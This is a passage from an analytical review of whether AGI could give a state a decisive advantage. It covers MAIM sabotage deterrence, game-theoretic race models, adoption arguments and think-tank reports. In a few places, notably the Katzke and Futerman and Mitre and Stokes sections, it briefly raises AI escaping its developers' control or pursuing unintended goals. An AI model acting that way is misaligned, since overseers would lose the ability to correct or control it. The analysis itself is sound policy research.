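That possibility is a problem for MAIM. A government that accepted the paper's reasoning should worry about any program that could neutralize its nuclear deterrent, even one that used only narrow software. The United States and the Soviet Union already had this worry in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting missile defenses, partly because a good enough shield might let its owner strike first without fearing retaliation. MAIM, however, is a plan for watching and disabling huge datacenters in which AIs build better AIs. A laboratory working on submarine detection might need neither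 a huge datacenter nor automated researchers. In practice, then, MAIM relies on the claim that only superintelligence can bring a monopoly, and the paper never defends that claim.

### Delaney's reconstruction

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

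1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI development.
3. If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war.

He counts China as losing nearly all its power if the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. He predicts that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because of Chinese sabotage or the threat of it. He recommends that the two countries develop AI slowly and safely together while each remains able to sabotage the other. A reader can accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation, for instance because a campaign of sabotage might lead to nuclear war.

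Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 percent and each of the other two about 60 percent, assuming that the earlier ones hold, which makes the probability of all three about 25 percent. He counts sabotage as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months. This is a weaker result than his first conclusion, under which the United States never builds superintelligence alone. If the American lead is six or seven months, as ChinaTalk estimates, a six-month delay would still let China nearly catch up, provided that China did not slow down too.

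The first claim is about what China expects, not what would actually happen. If Beijing thought superintelligence would be decisive, it would have a reason to attack even if it was wrong. China could also make the opposite mistake. Delaney notes that influential people there are more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so the country might be caught off guard. He adds that China has a reason to feel safer than the argument assumes, because even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon before the country that owned them noticed. China might also expect to catch up quickly by copying American methods or stealing models, in which case it would have no need to attack.

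### Detection, thresholds and escalation

The idea of attacking datacenters is older than MAIM. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, with member countries willing to bomb a datacenter that broke the rules. Both his plan and MAIM depend on outsiders being able to notice dangerous progress and stop it in time.

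In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could track a rival's AI progress well enough to know when to sabotage it. Spies would mostly watch chips, computing power and datacenters, so they might miss progress that came from better algorithms. His example is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025 because it had needed far less computing power than they expected. A breakthrough might also happen too quickly for a rival to respond, and the work might be spread over many laboratories. Spying could even make matters worse, because an agent who monitors a project is well placed to steal from it.

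These problems could lead to two kinds of mistake. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, conclude that it was about to build superintelligence, and recommend an attack on a harmless project. Or they might overlook a new kind of model until it was too late to act. Fear of the second mistake makes the first more likely. Each government also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which gives both a reason to attack early.

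Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad intelligence would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that, by most forecasts, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice. They are right that MAIM did not create the problem, but a plan for sabotage makes mistakes more dangerous, because a misread satellite photograph could lead to an attack instead of just a bad forecast. Their best answer is that armed forces will prepare such plans anyway, so governments would do better to discuss inspections and warning steps in advance. Inspections would help, though Arnold points out that some of the AI-assisted verification tools the plan relies on don't exist yet.

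Even a state with perfect intelligence about a rival's AI work would have to decide when to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose the intelligence recursion, which they define as fully autonomous research, as a threshold, but the shift to full autonomy may be gradual. Amodei's September 2026 essay described AI as increasingly able to build its successors while people were still involved. A foreign government would find it hard to tell when those people had stopped making much difference. Delaney worries that a state could exploit this by expanding its datacenters and training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

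Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague thresholds can still deter. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating it would have to be. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, but this is weak evidence of deterrence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A vague threshold for automating a research laboratory would also be harder to enforce, because automation, unlike a blackout, is not a public event.

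Sabotage could also escalate. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions ranges from cyberattacks, cable cutting and the assassination of researchers to missile strikes, tactical nuclear weapons and a high-altitude nuclear explosion that would wreck electronics across the United States. He thinks China is much less likely to take the more severe steps. AI is so closely tied to the rest of the economy and to military power that Washington might see an attack on datacenters as the start of a general war. But gradual steps would give both sides time to negotiate, and he thinks the American public would care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world.

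Small attacks can work as warnings only if the target knows who is sending them. In an earlier critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argued that AI sabotage would lack the clear attribution of a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it. That may be true of the risk in general, but they also want early attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line. A rival would learn very little from an untraceable fault in a cooling system, because the fault may look like bad engineering.

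Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND raised the more basic problem that a state that gives up its AI project to avoid sabotage loses roughly what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded. It might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its datacenters, and that the threat might steer it away from full automation toward safer methods. Both effects would be beneficial, but they would only slow the race. To make a state give up altogether, rivals would have to threaten something beyond the project, which would bring back the danger of a wider war.

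MAIM also requires a state to stay vulnerable. Delaney observes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want datacenters far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. Weak security would let China check on American projects and disable them, but it would also make the projects easier to steal. Other analysts would rather make such attacks less useful. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favors mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the AI industry more resilient.

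### The "suicide region"

Nuclear deterrence is supposed to work because the damage from a war would be so great that states are cautious about starting one. Tan (2026) uses a simple mathematical model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* to argue that this caution would fail in a race to AGI, by which he means AI that far exceeds human abilities.

He starts with a nuclear standoff. A state is considering a first strike that would be worth V if it succeeded. It would cost I to carry out and has a probability p of success, and if it failed, the state would suffer damage D. A state that holds its fire keeps the status quo, which counts as zero. Striking is therefore worthwhile only if V is greater than

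(I + (1 − p)D) / p.

Suppose that I is 1 and p is 0.9. V then has to exceed about 12 when D is 100 and about 112 when D is 1,000, so a state would need a larger gain to justify attacking if the retaliation would be worse.

In Tan's AGI race, p is the probability that the AGI is safe, and D is the damage to each country if it isn't. Holding back no longer preserves the status quo, because the rival will deploy its own AGI, with the same chance of disaster. Both states therefore face the expected damage, (1 − p)D, whichever of them goes first, so this term cancels when a state compares going first with going second. If the second mover gets none of the benefits, a state will deploy as soon as V exceeds I/p. With the same numbers as before, that threshold is about 1.1, whether D is 100 or 1,000.

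Suppose V is 10 and D is 100. A state that deploys first expects 9 from success, minus 10 for possible disaster and 1 for the cost, for a total of −2. A state that waits expects −10, so each state prefers to deploy even though its expected payoff is negative. Tan calls the range of V in which this happens the "suicide region". It runs from about 1.1 to 12 when D is 100, and from about 1.1 to 112 when D is 1,000. Raising D therefore doesn't make states more willing to wait, but widens the range in which they deploy at an expected loss.

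That the second mover gets nothing is Tan's assumption, which he supports by citing Bostrom, so the model cannot be evidence that AGI would be decisive. Relaxing the assumption makes racing less attractive. If the second mover receives a share S of the benefits, the threshold becomes

I / ((1 − 2S)p).

It rises as the share grows, and when the two states split the benefits equally, neither has any reason to go first. But D still drops out of the formula, because both states suffer the disaster equally whether or not they share the benefits.

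D could re-enter the threshold if the state that holds back had a way to avoid the disaster, and sabotage might provide one. Suppose a state that waits can stop its rival's deployment with probability q. If sabotage costs nothing and the second mover still gets none of the benefits, the threshold becomes (I + q(1 − p)D)/p. This extension of Tan's model gives his AGI race when q = 0 and his nuclear standoff when q = 1.

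| Situation (I = 1, p = 0.9) | Threshold when D = 100 | Threshold when D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear first strike | 12.2 | 112.2 |
| AGI race, second mover gets nothing | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| AGI race, second mover gets a quarter | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| AGI race, second mover gets 40 percent | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| AGI race, equal shares | No reason to go first | No reason to go first |
| AGI race, second mover gets nothing, sabotage works half the time | 6.7 | 56.7 |

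The last row is the model's best case for MAIM, because even unreliable sabotage would make states respond to the size of the danger again. But the calculation leaves out retaliation, mistaken attacks and the possibility that sabotage starts a war, which are the main objections to MAIM.

The rows on sharing suggest that small concessions would do little. Tan calculates the share at which a state would wait as long as a planner looking after both countries would want. With D at 100 and the other numbers unchanged, that share is about 48 percent, nearly an equal split. This estimate may be too pessimistic if the state that loses the race keeps its nuclear deterrent. The model treats the benefits as a fixed sum that the two states divide, but a country that was sure of its independence might mind coming second much less, which would make V smaller.

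Tan also shows that when each state believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, going first seems to reduce the risk of disaster, so a larger D becomes a reason to hurry. In the example with D at 100, the threshold falls to zero if a state gives itself a 90 percent chance of building a safe AGI and its rival 89 percent. Tan cites Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk as people who have justified building advanced AI partly on the grounds that they trust themselves more than their competitors.

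## Analysts who treat decisive advantage as possible but not assured

Tan's model assumes that the state that comes second in a race to AGI gets nothing. Several analysts at Washington think tanks and at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, leave open whether this is true. They want governments to plan for the possibility that AGI gives one state a decisive advantage, but they say this would depend on conditions, many of which have little to do with how intelligent the AI is.

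### Wonder weapons and systemic shifts

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine an AI company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Mitre had published a RAND paper on the subject with Joel Predd a month earlier.

Mitre's first problem is that such a system might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that is decisive for its first owner. His example is a tool so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyberdefenses that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the victim could not strike back in kind. The phrase adapts a Cold War term for a nuclear attack that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate, but Mitre's version disables the victim's cyber forces, not its missiles. He expects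 a wonder weapon to disrupt the military balance in important regions, which is closer to subnuclear dominance than to ruling the world.

The second problem is a "systemic shift", in which several countries get access to AGI, their armed forces adopt it at scale, and old trade-offs in warfare change. For instance, hidden forces might become easier to find, or many cheap weapons might start to beat a few precise ones. Mitre relies on the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose history of military innovation suggests that the ability to adopt a new technology matters more than inventing it first.

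These two problems arise under almost opposite conditions. A wonder weapon has to appear suddenly, because a rival with a few years' warning could copy it or repair its networks. A systemic shift depends on wide adoption, so a country that reorganizes its forces well could benefit even if someone else built the first AGI. Mitre gives no odds for either. In a video accompanying the testimony, he advises the government to let military operators experiment with AI, partly to look for paths to a wonder weapon, and to plan for a technological surprise from China. He doesn't argue that only AGI could produce a wonder weapon. The tool in his example has a single job that a specialized system might be able to do.

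*The Path of Most Resistance*, an essay from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that even a strategic surprise from AGI would require applications that are "both transparent and integrated into military capabilities". If that is right, wonder weapons should be rare. Mitre's example of a cyberweapon may be the hardest case for this view, since its operators could use it from the desks where they already work, with much less integration than a new kind of tank would need.

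The other three problems are that AGI could help amateurs build weapons, escape its owners' control, or destabilize relations between the great powers. The last is directly relevant to decisive advantage. Mitre warns that governments' beliefs about a first-mover advantage could matter as much as the technology itself, because a state that fears falling behind may arm or attack even if its fear is unfounded.

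### How players reacted to a first-mover prize

RAND has explored such beliefs in a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Participants play senior officials who discuss a crisis under a simulated national security adviser and recommend a course of action to the president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario named Two Moonshots. First, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

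Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require the government to cut short its normal procedures. Participants' views of the advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American work, while those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China.

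The participants also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting lead, but that would require agreement on what to measure.

The exercises don't prove that believing in a decisive advantage makes people aggressive, because participants judged the advantage for themselves, and those who already favored confrontation may have been readier to believe in it. Still, the pattern fits Mitre's warning, and it appeared before anyone in the game had established that AGI was decisive.

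### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when a race to AGI has this structure.

In their model, two countries choose at the same time whether to keep a baseline pace or to accelerate and neglect risk. Exactly one builds AGI first and receives A. The other receives B, which covers what a country can gain by adopting an AGI that somebody else built. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, each country's payoff falls by c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war between great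 powers.

A country whose rival stays at the baseline improves its odds by accelerating, but it also brings on the cost. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the cost c is larger than the left-hand side, the race becomes a coordination game, in which neither country wants to speed up first. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the better odds are worth 16. A cost of 10 then gives a prisoner's dilemma, and a cost of 30 gives a coordination game.

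| What the countries do | Payoffs when c = 10 | Payoffs when c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for the one that accelerates, 34 for the other | 46 for the one that accelerates, 14 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

In both columns, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too. A shared fear of AGI is therefore not enough to stop the race. Each country also needs a way to check that the other is holding back, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so strongly.

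This last result depends on the model's debatable assumption that both countries suffer the full harm once either accelerates, even if the cautious one wins and builds its AGI carefully. If they suffered it only when an accelerating country won, a country facing an accelerating rival would do better to stay cautious whenever the harm was above about 53, with the other numbers unchanged. Staying cautious would give it a 30 percent chance of winning and so avoiding the disaster.

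The gap between A and B reflects how decisive the advantage is. B is large and the gap is small if the loser keeps its independence and can adopt the winner's technology, but B is close to zero if the winner can dictate terms. B might even be negative, though the model does not allow for that. A big prize does not produce a dilemma by itself, because the incentive to race also depends on how much accelerating improves a country's odds. If it barely improved them, so that x was 0.45, the prize in the example would add only 4 to the incentive to race.

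Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, while collecting returns from ordinary AI progress. A country that breaks an agreement to go slowly can expect its rival to speed up from the next round on, and this can sustain an agreement that would fail in a single round. With a cost of 10, and with the same interim returns at either pace, the agreement holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the current round is below 62.5 percent. Cheating improves a country's odds only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts, but it brings on the cost either way. So a government that thinks AGI is both decisive and imminent has the least reason to keep an agreement. Slow detection also weakens the agreement, because it gives a cheat more time before its rival responds.

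The model cannot test whether decisive advantage requires general AI, because Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI, with materially different payoffs. Ordinary AI can bring returns along the way, but never the prize. They also assume that both countries have the same view of the risks and benefits, whereas the players in Two Moonshots could not agree on these even when they had the same reports. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses a different series of games and also finds that shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation, in his case when the risks accumulate.

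### Why a decisive weapon might be a reason not to race

Katzke and Futerman describe a race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A trust dilemma is another name for the kind of coordination game in the right-hand column above. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did and contradict their text.) *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point and credits Katja Grace with making it earlier.

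They mainly argue that a decisive advantage makes racing more dangerous as well as more rewarding. In the RAND model's terms, it increases c as well as the gap between A and B. They give three reasons.

One danger is war, because rivals would have the motive for sabotage that MAIM relies on. The leader could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then they would not be racing. It could also try to hide the project, though Katzke and Futerman think its size would make that very difficult. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spare time for safety. Without good security, spies could steal the research and erase the lead, but rivals who can't steal it may turn to force.

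The country that built the AI could also lose control of it. An AI that could overpower every army in the world could overpower that country's army too. If its abilities grew too fast for other states to keep up, research on controlling it would probably fall behind as well.

The third danger is that whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or a few officials, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. That would make a coup much more likely to succeed. Katzke and Futerman think this undermines the usual American reason for racing, which is to protect liberal democracy from China.

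They tie decisive advantage to a sudden leap in capability partly because rivals would see a gradual lead coming and have time to intervene.

This is a strong reply to people who justify a race by pointing to decisive advantage, because it starts from their premise. However, it does not establish that the added danger outweighs the added benefit, and one of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how it might not. Suppose the United States gives itself a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence, and believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, it will go ahead, accepting a 10 percent risk of catastrophe to avoid a 20 percent one. Restraint makes sense for such a government only if something lowers the chance that China will build a superintelligence.

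Katzke and Futerman propose to do that with inspections. They are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, as weapons programs were in past cases where inspection worked. This seems more plausible for a secret government laboratory than for today's AI companies, which sell general models to the public while developing more powerful ones.

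### Making second place survivable

Frelinger and Mueller, whose "AGI Rideout" strategy appeared in April 2026, would rather reduce what a country loses by coming second than try to win the race or slow it down. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Submarines and hardened missile silos gave the superpowers that ability, so neither had to fire first for fear of losing its weapons. Frelinger and Mueller draw on this history to recommend a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they develop. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options as possible afterwards.

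Abraham and colleagues' formula helps to show how this differs from deterrence by sabotage. The threat of sabotage makes racing less likely to succeed, which moves x closer to one half. Resilience makes it less terrible to come second, which raises B. In the example with a cost of 10, raising x from 0.3 to 0.4 cuts the temptation to race from 16 to 8, and raising B from 20 to 60 does exactly the same. Either change turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. But sabotage might start a war, which the calculation leaves out, while spare datacenters and better cyberdefenses threaten nobody. (Some countermeasures, such as a missile shield, are less innocent.)

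Rideout can work only if a country that is somewhat behind can devise countermeasures in time. Aschenbrenner thinks it could not, because the leader in superintelligence would be ahead in every field the trailing country might turn to. If he is right, no affordable amount of resilience would raise B much. If the leader's new weapons arrive one at a time and take years to build, Frelinger and Mueller have the better plan.

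RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) also distinguishes temporary leads from lasting ones, though its subject is economic dominance. An early lead in AGI lasts if better AI, wider use and reinvestment reinforce one another, so that the gap keeps growing. A laboratory with the best model but few customers would not meet this condition, so adoption is part of what could make a lead decisive.

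### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026) offer governments that cannot tell whether AGI will be decisive a way to set a budget without choosing a single forecast. Their essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, was written for *Foreign Affairs* and reposted by the website Kritik Bakis. Sullivan was the American national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman built AI systems for the government.

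They describe eight possible worlds, based on three questions with two answers each. Will AI progress toward superintelligence, or will it remain "bounded and jagged", meaning limited for a time and brilliant at some tasks but poor at others? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard for rivals to copy? Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or concentrating on using and imitating what others build?

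Sullivan and Feldman write that with superintelligence, "even a narrow lead could prove decisive". How long the lead would last depends on how hard it is to copy. If copying is hard and China is racing, Washington might need something like a new Manhattan Project, with secrecy, tight export controls and emergency powers over industry. If copying is hard and China is not racing, the United States leads alone, at least until China decides to race, which they expect it would do almost overnight. If copying is easy, any dominance is short, and the United States should stay at the frontier but also spend heavily on defenses against threats that will soon come from many directions.

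No one wins decisively in the four worlds where AI stays bounded and jagged. The leader's position is more comfortable if copying is difficult, but if copying is easy, the contest is over adoption and exports, as with 5G mobile networks. Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check what the policy would do in the others. They give no probabilities, so including superintelligence in half the worlds does not imply that it has a 50% chance of happening.

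The framework is useful for exposing assumptions, but Sullivan and Feldman never explain why a single application of bounded AI could not be decisive. They expect bounded AI to have impressive military applications, yet they treat the stakes as lower in all four worlds where AI is bounded. A jagged AI could be extraordinary at one strategically vital task, such as locating submarines, and hopeless at most others. If rivals could not copy it, its owner might gain a large military advantage without superintelligence.

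### From AGI to national power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), asks how a state would turn AGI into power. Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is about to, without predicting that it will. He argues that the conversion would not be automatic, because the AGI would have to carry out specific valuable tasks more cheaply or effectively than the alternatives. He thinks that for some purposes the conversion might not work at all.

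A navy would gain nothing by replacing a specialized sonar classifier with an AGI that reads sonar equally well but costs a hundred times as much to run. To be worthwhile, the AGI would have to do something the classifier could not, or replace enough separate systems to lower the total cost.

Stokes identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

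1. It could increase economic growth and productive capacity.
2. It could give one state more influence over the information that people around the world see.
3. It could provide new military capabilities.
4. It could escape control or pursue goals its developers did not intend, on a large scale.
5. It could have political effects that follow from the other changes.

Only one of these is directly military, and a state could lose power through some of them. A country might gain formidable weapons and still end up weaker if the same technology disrupted its society, which is why Stokes recommends programs to cushion the social effects. He also advises Washington to balance near-term and long-term investments in AI, which a planner who was sure that only AGI mattered would have little reason to do.

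Stokes still considers a rival's AGI a threat. He wants the US government to rehearse the decision to block a Chinese AGI project, including when and how to do it, and to be ready to steal or copy the technology if China succeeds first. He calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option, after sabotage and cyberattack. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes that passage but presents his report as a call for air strikes. It also wrongly claims that he considers AGI inevitable.

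Stokes divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. That would complicate any plan to intervene at the last moment. It would also make a sudden decisive advantage less likely, because without a clear threshold there may be no single moment when one country pulls ahead.

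The table compares the conditions these analysts set, and what their arguments imply about narrow AI.

| Author | Condition for decisive advantage | Role given to narrow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mitre, with Predd | A wonder weapon emerges suddenly | Possibly enough for a weapon with a single job, though Mitre discusses only AGI |
| Abraham and colleagues | The first country's payoff far exceeds the second's | Ordinary AI brings returns before AGI arrives, but not the prize |
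| Katzke and Futerman | A sudden leap in capability that also undermines nuclear retaliation | Several superhuman narrow systems might match AGI's economic benefits |
| Frelinger and Mueller | The country that is behind lacks the resilience and countermeasures to cope | Narrow AI weapons are among the threats that countermeasures would have to meet |
| Sullivan and Feldman | Superintelligence is achievable, and the lead lasts only if copying is hard | Bounded AI is worth adopting and exporting widely, but brings no decisive break |
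| Stokes, for CNAS | The state can turn AGI into power at an acceptable cost | Narrow AI is one of the alternatives that AGI has to beat |

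## Skeptics who expect gains from adopting AI widely

Stokes asks how a state would turn AGI into power. Other writers think this step, which they call adoption or diffusion, will largely decide the contest between the United States and China, and they expect it to take decades. In their view, a country gains more from using ordinary AI throughout its economy and armed forces than from being first to AGI. If they are right, a sudden decisive advantage is unlikely, whether from AGI or from a single specialized weapon. The nearest thing to it would be a lead built slowly through hundreds of modest improvements.

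### How electricity changed armed forces

Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, base their expectation of gains from wide adoption on the history of electricity. They classify electricity and AI as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, come to be used almost everywhere, and deliver their full benefits only after other things change to suit them. They exclude nuclear fission because it had few military uses.

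The electrification of factories shows why the benefits come late. A nineteenth-century factory ran on one steam engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who merely replaced the engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. In an earlier draft of the article, Ding and Dafoe (2021) report that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the horsepower in American factories in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919. The full effect on productivity came in the 1920s, about four decades after the first industrial dynamos.

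Armed forces were also slow to adopt electricity, and it helped them in ways that few people had predicted. Navies got searchlights, radio, and instruments that let one officer aim and fire all of a battleship's big guns together, while popular writers around 1900 had expected death rays. Electricity also made mass production possible. Britain entered the First World War with 154 airplanes, and by the war's end its factories were building 30,000 a year.

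A shortage of skilled workers and resistance from senior officers caused much of the delay. Before the war, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100, so the army struggled to keep its electricians. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

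Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favors armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry, and they test this by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian military sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidized manufacturers, and in 1904 it was the first to jam enemy radio in combat. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and when the First World War cut off imports, its factories could not make critical parts such as high-voltage transformers. One of the two Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914 had only 25 telephones. The Germans could follow Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Falling behind in adoption can therefore be disastrous, even for an army that pioneered one of the technology's uses.

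To check whether Russia lagged in everything, Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, which had too few uses to count as a general-purpose technology. The gap there was smaller. British submarines sank 15 merchant ships in the Baltic, and Russia's Bars class sank eight. Submarines are an imperfect control because they depended on electrical equipment, and the draft acknowledges that Russia had relied on Germany for its diesel-electric engines.

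The dates that Ding and Dafoe give for individual technologies suggest a further limit to their argument.

| Technology | First military use | Wide adoption | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1900 | 1914 | 14 |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | 1938, in the German air force | About 20 |
| Electric firing of British naval guns | Early 1870s | 1914, in half the battle fleet | About 40 |
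| Submarines, for comparison | 1900 | 1913, in all leading navies | 13 |

Naval radio, one application of electricity, spread about as quickly as the submarine. Electricity as a whole took much longer, partly because inventors kept finding new uses for it, including radar in the 1940s. A state might therefore gain a great deal from one application of AI long before AI transforms its armed forces.

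Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI to the early 2010s and calculate that, if AI follows electricity's timetable, its most important military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They present this as a rough guide based on a single case. In their draft, they mention evidence that newer technologies have taken less time to raise productivity, and in both versions they note that AI differs from electricity because some AI systems can act on their own.

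Ding and Dafoe also disagree with Michael Horowitz, on whom Mitre relies, about who benefits. Horowitz suggested that commercially driven AI might spread quickly to armed forces around the world, which would make early leads in narrow AI hard to keep. If he is right, narrow AI is unlikely to bring a lasting advantage, which would require something rivals could not easily copy. Ding and Dafoe expect slow adoption to protect the leader, provided it also has the stronger civilian AI industry.

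### Why a better model is not yet a better navy

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about AI itself in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people should expect AI to behave like a tool that spreads through society, and should not treat it as a new species. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

They distinguish inventing AI methods from making useful products and from adopting those products. In Narayanan's slides on the paper, large language models are an invention, and a code editor built on one is a product. Adoption starts when individuals use the editor to write simple apps, and goes further when people change how they work to take advantage of it.

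Each of these can only move so fast. An AI company may improve its model within months, but a product also has to work reliably outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organizations and regulators change slowly. They also warn that high scores on exams and benchmarks measure progress in methods and poorly predict economic effects.

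For a navy, the invention might be a better way to find faint signals in noise. A contractor would then have to build it into a sonar system that worked on a rolling ship with old computers. Finally, the navy would have to certify the system, buy it for the fleet, train crews and change how it patrols.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country takes two years to research new military equipment, three to develop it and five to adopt it, ten in all. AI that makes research ten times as fast cuts the total only to 8.2 years. A rival whose research is no faster, but which adopts new equipment in three years instead of five, finishes in eight. If AI also speeds up development tenfold, the first country's total falls to 5.5 years, five of which are adoption. The century of military progress in a decade that Aschenbrenner describes requires AI to speed up research, development and adoption.

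Narayanan and Kapoor see no single point at which AI would suddenly transform everything. In a May 2025 essay summarized by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they call treating AGI as a milestone for transformative AI "seductive but misguided". In their paper, they go further and call superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, an incoherent idea. The argument about adoption would hold even if the idea were coherent, because a superintelligence's designs would still have to be put into use.

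Their position is also compatible with AI becoming powerful. The EA Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan's comments as predicting gradual progress, over a few decades, to something very like AGI, which could replace people in much of their work. It argues that "normal" is the wrong word for such a future.

### What a race for AGI might cost

*The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2025, argues that rushing to build AGI could leave the United States with the world's best models but still behind countries that use AI better. It compares AI to the car. Nikolaus Otto, a German, invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but companies around the world profited from it, and Ford's early dominance came from its production methods.

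The essay cites industry estimates that more than 80 percent of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88 percent of pilot projects never reach production. It recommends AI training for public employees, better government data systems, and billions of dollars for procurement, especially at the Pentagon. It also points out that China plans to spread AI through its industries by 2027, though China is investing in AGI too.

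The choice between AGI and adoption may be less stark than the essay's title suggests. The essay concedes that support for research, chips and power supplies would help with both. Private companies also pay for most of the race to AGI. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) reports that American private investment in AI came to $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent $3.3 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2025. Canceling every federal AGI project would therefore free relatively little money for adoption. Officials would do more harm if they neglected the tedious work of procurement and training because they expected AGI to make it unnecessary.

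Webster, an energy and security analyst at the Atlantic Council, describes three camps with different budgets:

- Sprinters think AGI is imminent and will give its first owner lasting, probably permanent, geopolitical advantages. Webster includes Amodei, Altman and Musk. A government that agreed with them might scrap its next fighter or attack submarine to pay for AI.
- Marathoners expect AI to improve one industry after another, without AGI by 2030 and possibly without it ever. They would spend more on running existing models than on training new ones, and on power supplies, batteries and engineers. Webster thinks most experts in both countries belong here.
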